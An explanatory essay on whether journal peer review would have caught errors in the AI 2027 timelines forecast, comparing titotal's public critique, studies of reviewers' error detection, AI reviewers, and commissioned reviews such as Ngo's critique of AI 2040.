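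The bug may have made the forecast more accurate. It made the predicted date earlier, while the authors seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would start to speed up research, so the two mistakes partly cancel. Reviewers in March 2025 could not have known that, but they could have run the speedup formula backwards, or changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and seen that the most likely date hardly moved.

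## Whether journal review would have done better

Tyler Cowen said titotal's critique vindicated his long-standing view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". He quoted titotal's list of problems in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, a short post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and called the authors' answer to titotal a "not very good non-response".

titotal's critique supports part of Cowen's argument, because it showed that a careful outsider could find faults in the model. But Cowen gave no reason to think a journal's referees would have read it as carefully as titotal did. The demand for formal modelling is odder, because the timelines model was a formal model. titotal could examine it in detail, and run it backwards to 2022 to compare it with history, because the authors had turned their assumptions into equations and released the code. That comparison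 would have been impossible if Kokotajlo had offered only his intuitions.

Mowshowitz thought Cowen's conclusion was absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). He thought the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post a wrong answer at length, listen to the objections and make the model less wrong, as Lifland was doing. He also thought titotal was judging a forecast by the standards of physics. He argued that most other claims about the future of AI would fail the same scrutiny much sooner, because somebody had made them up.

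Mowshowitz's case is awkward for him because he was one of the draft readers, and the team says none of them raised titotal's objections. As he says, public criticism succeeded where private comments had failed, but only after the scenario had reached its audience.

A reader objected under his post that most people who will ever read AI 2027 will have read the version that nobody had properly reviewed. On LessWrong, another commenter argued that a journal's editor would have arranged a careful review in time. The commenter thought most of the audience lacked the time or expertise to check the method and would never see a later critique. Those readers would, however, notice pages of serious-looking supplements and assume the authors knew what they were talking about. People can also still criticise a paper after a journal publishes it, and this point is hard to answer. titotal could have written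 his critique of a refereed model too, so its value is no argument against having referees.

The blogger Dynomight (2025) defended doing without journal review more fully in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*. Dynomight argued that authors who need to please referees write densely and hide the weaknesses in their work, and that referees are unpaid, distracted and drawn from the same community, so they share its blind spots. Dynomight guessed that refereed papers contain ten to a hundred times as many mistakes as people generally believe. The alternative is for someone to post ideas quickly, a critic to post objections just as quickly, and the author to accept some and explain why the others are wrong. Dynomight thought the argument over AI 2027 had come close to this.

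One of Dynomight's readers replied that academic machine learning already works roughly this way, and works worse than the rest of computer science. The reader argued that clever public criticism goes to a few famous papers, while nobody writes a LessWrong post about a paper that barely got into a specialist conference. Peer review at least ensures that some expert reads the obscure papers.

AI 2027 was famous enough to attract a critic, titotal, who examined the model only after the scenario had kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views. Mowshowitz called this a sensible rule and summed it up as "Earn it with views". Under such a rule, critics check work only after it has reached a large audience.

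### How many errors referees catch

Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and trained some of them after the first paper.

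*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper they reviewed, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. A typical reviewer therefore missed about 70%. Training raised the count on the second paper from about two to about three, but the benefit had faded six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

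Editors usually ask more than one referee, which helps. If each referee independently had a 29% chance of catching each error, two would catch about 49% of the errors and three about 64%. But some errors are harder to spot than others, and one that only a tenth of referees would notice has a 73% chance of getting past all three.

The *BMJ* result probably understates what referees can do. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and some may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject a paper. Of the untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, so referees can evidently recognise bad work even when they miss most of its errors.

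A journal's decision to accept or reject AI 2027 would have been less useful than a list of its faults. If a journal had rejected the timelines forecast, the team could still have published it on its own website, and few readers would have heard about the rejection.

Anonymity may matter less than its defenders think. An earlier trial varied whether reviewers knew who had written a paper and whether they signed their reports. The 221 reviewers who responded each commented on about two of the paper's weaknesses, and the groups did not differ significantly. But that trial used strangers, and a junior researcher commenting on a friend's draft may behave differently.

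Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree only weakly with one another, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reviews this literature. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of those papers, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Acceptance by one journal would therefore have given the public only weak evidence about the quality of the timelines model.

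AI reviewers now do well on similar tests, though results vary widely by system. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the best system detected about 71% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, while two others each detected less than 3%.

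These rates aren't directly comparable with the *BMJ* figures, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, which could leave an author with many bad objections to answer. The seven errors that every system missed were all ones Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. This gap is worrying for a model like AI 2027's, since one of titotal's main complaints was that the authors gave no reason for an important number.

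### What a referee could have found by reading

Referees can rarely check a paper's calculations. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on statistical mistakes in health research, points out that they seldom have the data or code and would not realistically have time to use them. Rerunning the calculations can reveal many problems. In a test described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers.

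The AI 2027 team released its code, so a referee would have been in an unusually good position to check the work. But even without the code, a referee could have found many of the faults that titotal did.

| Fault in the timelines forecast | What a referee needed to find it |
|---|---|
| No reason for making each doubling 10% shorter | The write-up |
| An argument about release delays that pointed the wrong way | The write-up |
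| A time horizon that becomes infinite within four years | The write-up and a line of algebra |
| A graph that used 15% where the model used 10% | The story and the write-up side by side |
| Curves that fit past AI progress poorly | The write-up, METR's data and a plot |
| A fitted benchmark curve that the simulation never used | A table in the write-up for the first clue, then the code |
| A speedup formula that implied too much past acceleration | The formula and a calculation for 2022 |

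The first four need only an attentive reader with an hour or two and some school mathematics. The benchmark curve and the speedup formula are harder, and even titotal, who had the code, did not fully understand either at first.

A second reader can also pursue a problem that the first noticed but didn't pursue. titotal noticed that Lifland and Jurkovic, who differed enormously over the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, had chosen the same median for a similar threshold in their other method. He found this weird and moved on. Mowshowitz wanted to look at it more closely, because the thresholds seemed important and he couldn't see how the two sets of choices fitted together.

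Referees catch only a minority of errors, but almost none of the draft readers had opened the timelines write-up, so even a mediocre referee would probably have caught something they missed. The main advantage of a journal would have been that someone had to read this dull part. The team could have got the same advantage without a journal by asking two or three modellers to try to break the simulation.

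### What the delay would have cost

Dynomight's reader said review takes about three months for a computer science conference and two years for a journal. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in early 2027, about two years after publication. A three-month review would have used about an eighth of that time. A two-year review would have ended in the spring of 2027, when readers could have checked whether the forecast had come true.

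The METR report behind the model's time-horizon method was also very new, and titotal warned that nobody had replicated it or reviewed it for a journal. If the authors had used only refereed evidence, they would have had to leave out their main data on the trend.

Open criticism was no slower than conference review would have been, since titotal's critique also took a little under three months. But a conference would have held the work back during that time, whereas the website was already drawing most of its early readers.

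Authors can avoid most of this delay by having a supplement reviewed while they finish the rest. That was difficult for AI 2027 because the team finished its models late. An earlier deadline for the models would have helped more than a later launch.

### Reviews that authors commission

Some organisations have used arrangements that fall between journal review and comments on a Google Doc. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, sought outside reviews of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by its researcher Joe Carlsmith. He then published the reviews, including one by Kokotajlo. Carlsmith had broken his argument into premises and given each a probability, and the reviewers gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 ran from far below 1% to more than 75%.

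Carlsmith did not need an editor's approval to publish, and his own employer had commissioned the reviews. But anyone could see which premises each reviewer rejected, which most journals don't make public. It also seems to have helped that reviewers had to give a probability for each premise, because even a friendly reviewer then had to consider each one instead of praising the draft in general terms.

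CFG's expert group worked on the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Its 20 members came from academia, civil society and government, and CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations. CFG sent them a first draft in September 2024 and held feedback sessions that November. The organisers asked everyone whether the scenarios were plausible and what they left out, and asked specialists questions in their own fields, such as whether advanced AI could help develop biological weapons.

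The panel's advice changed the work. CFG's first draft assumed that an arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. CFG wrote two endings after experts suggested that countries might instead settle into a long, tense rivalry. It also published the names of the people it consulted, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and three of its own senior fellows.

The process had drawbacks. It took eight months from construction to final text, and some experts who had agreed to take part could not finish. CFG added later events to the scenarios, including the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, without structured outside feedback. It also chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, so the panel had no forecast like the one in AI 2027 to check. Experts in a discussion can judge whether an arms race is plausible, but they are unlikely to find a bug in a simulation unless someone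 asks them to examine it.

### The critique published with AI 2040

Kokotajlo had told the climate researcher that his team might print sceptics' critiques alongside its future work. The team, the AI Futures Project, had an opportunity to do so in July 2026, when it released its next big scenario. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario came with more than a dozen supplements.

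The team had employed Richard Ngo as a part-time consultant for about a year, mainly to criticise the scenario and suggest improvements. It acted on some of his suggestions and rejected others. It then asked him to write up his remaining objections, which he published on the day of the launch. Ngo told readers not to treat him as fully unbiased, because the team had paid him for the work. He also said that the team had not reviewed his essay.

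He had three main objections. First, an optimistic forecast mixes what the authors want with what they consider realistic, so a reader cannot tell whether they favour handing power to AIs in 2040 or merely expect nothing better. He had advised them to remove every date after the US–China agreement, but they put one in the title. Second, he thought the scenario too readily assumed a race with China and paid too little attention to politics inside each country. Third, he doubted the sharp takeoff. He argued that AI's test results had far outpaced its effect on the world, and he expected the AI industry to gain power gradually over ten to twenty years.

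These serious disagreements drew substantive replies. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, had pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz thought a story without dates would have invited more ridicule. Kokotajlo rejected the charge that the team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He said that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research was a real-world effect, probably the most important one.

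This comes close to the climate researcher's lighter request, for expert commentary published with the report. On launch day, readers could see how a well-informed critic disagreed with the authors about the speed of AI progress. It falls well short of the stronger request, for a panel that included sceptics and had to vouch for the work before release. Ngo was one person, the authors had chosen and paid him, and he could not stop or delay publication.

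The critique may not have reached many people either, since those who don't read the scenario are unlikely to read an essay about its framing. Mowshowitz predicted that most people who encountered the plan would never read it and would know it only as a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China.

Ngo also kept to the high-level framing, because he disagreed with so much of it that he found the details hard to evaluate. Those details include an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, and an economic model in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Another early reviewer, Andy Masley, looked into some of the consequences, including the effect of data centres on the world's energy system. He found few holes in the conclusions but took no position on the assumptions behind them. After the launch, a reader pointed out that a footnote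 gave the growth in world output as "200x orders of magnitude". That was only a typo, but someone as stubborn as titotal should check the economic model, and the team could have hired such a reader before publication.
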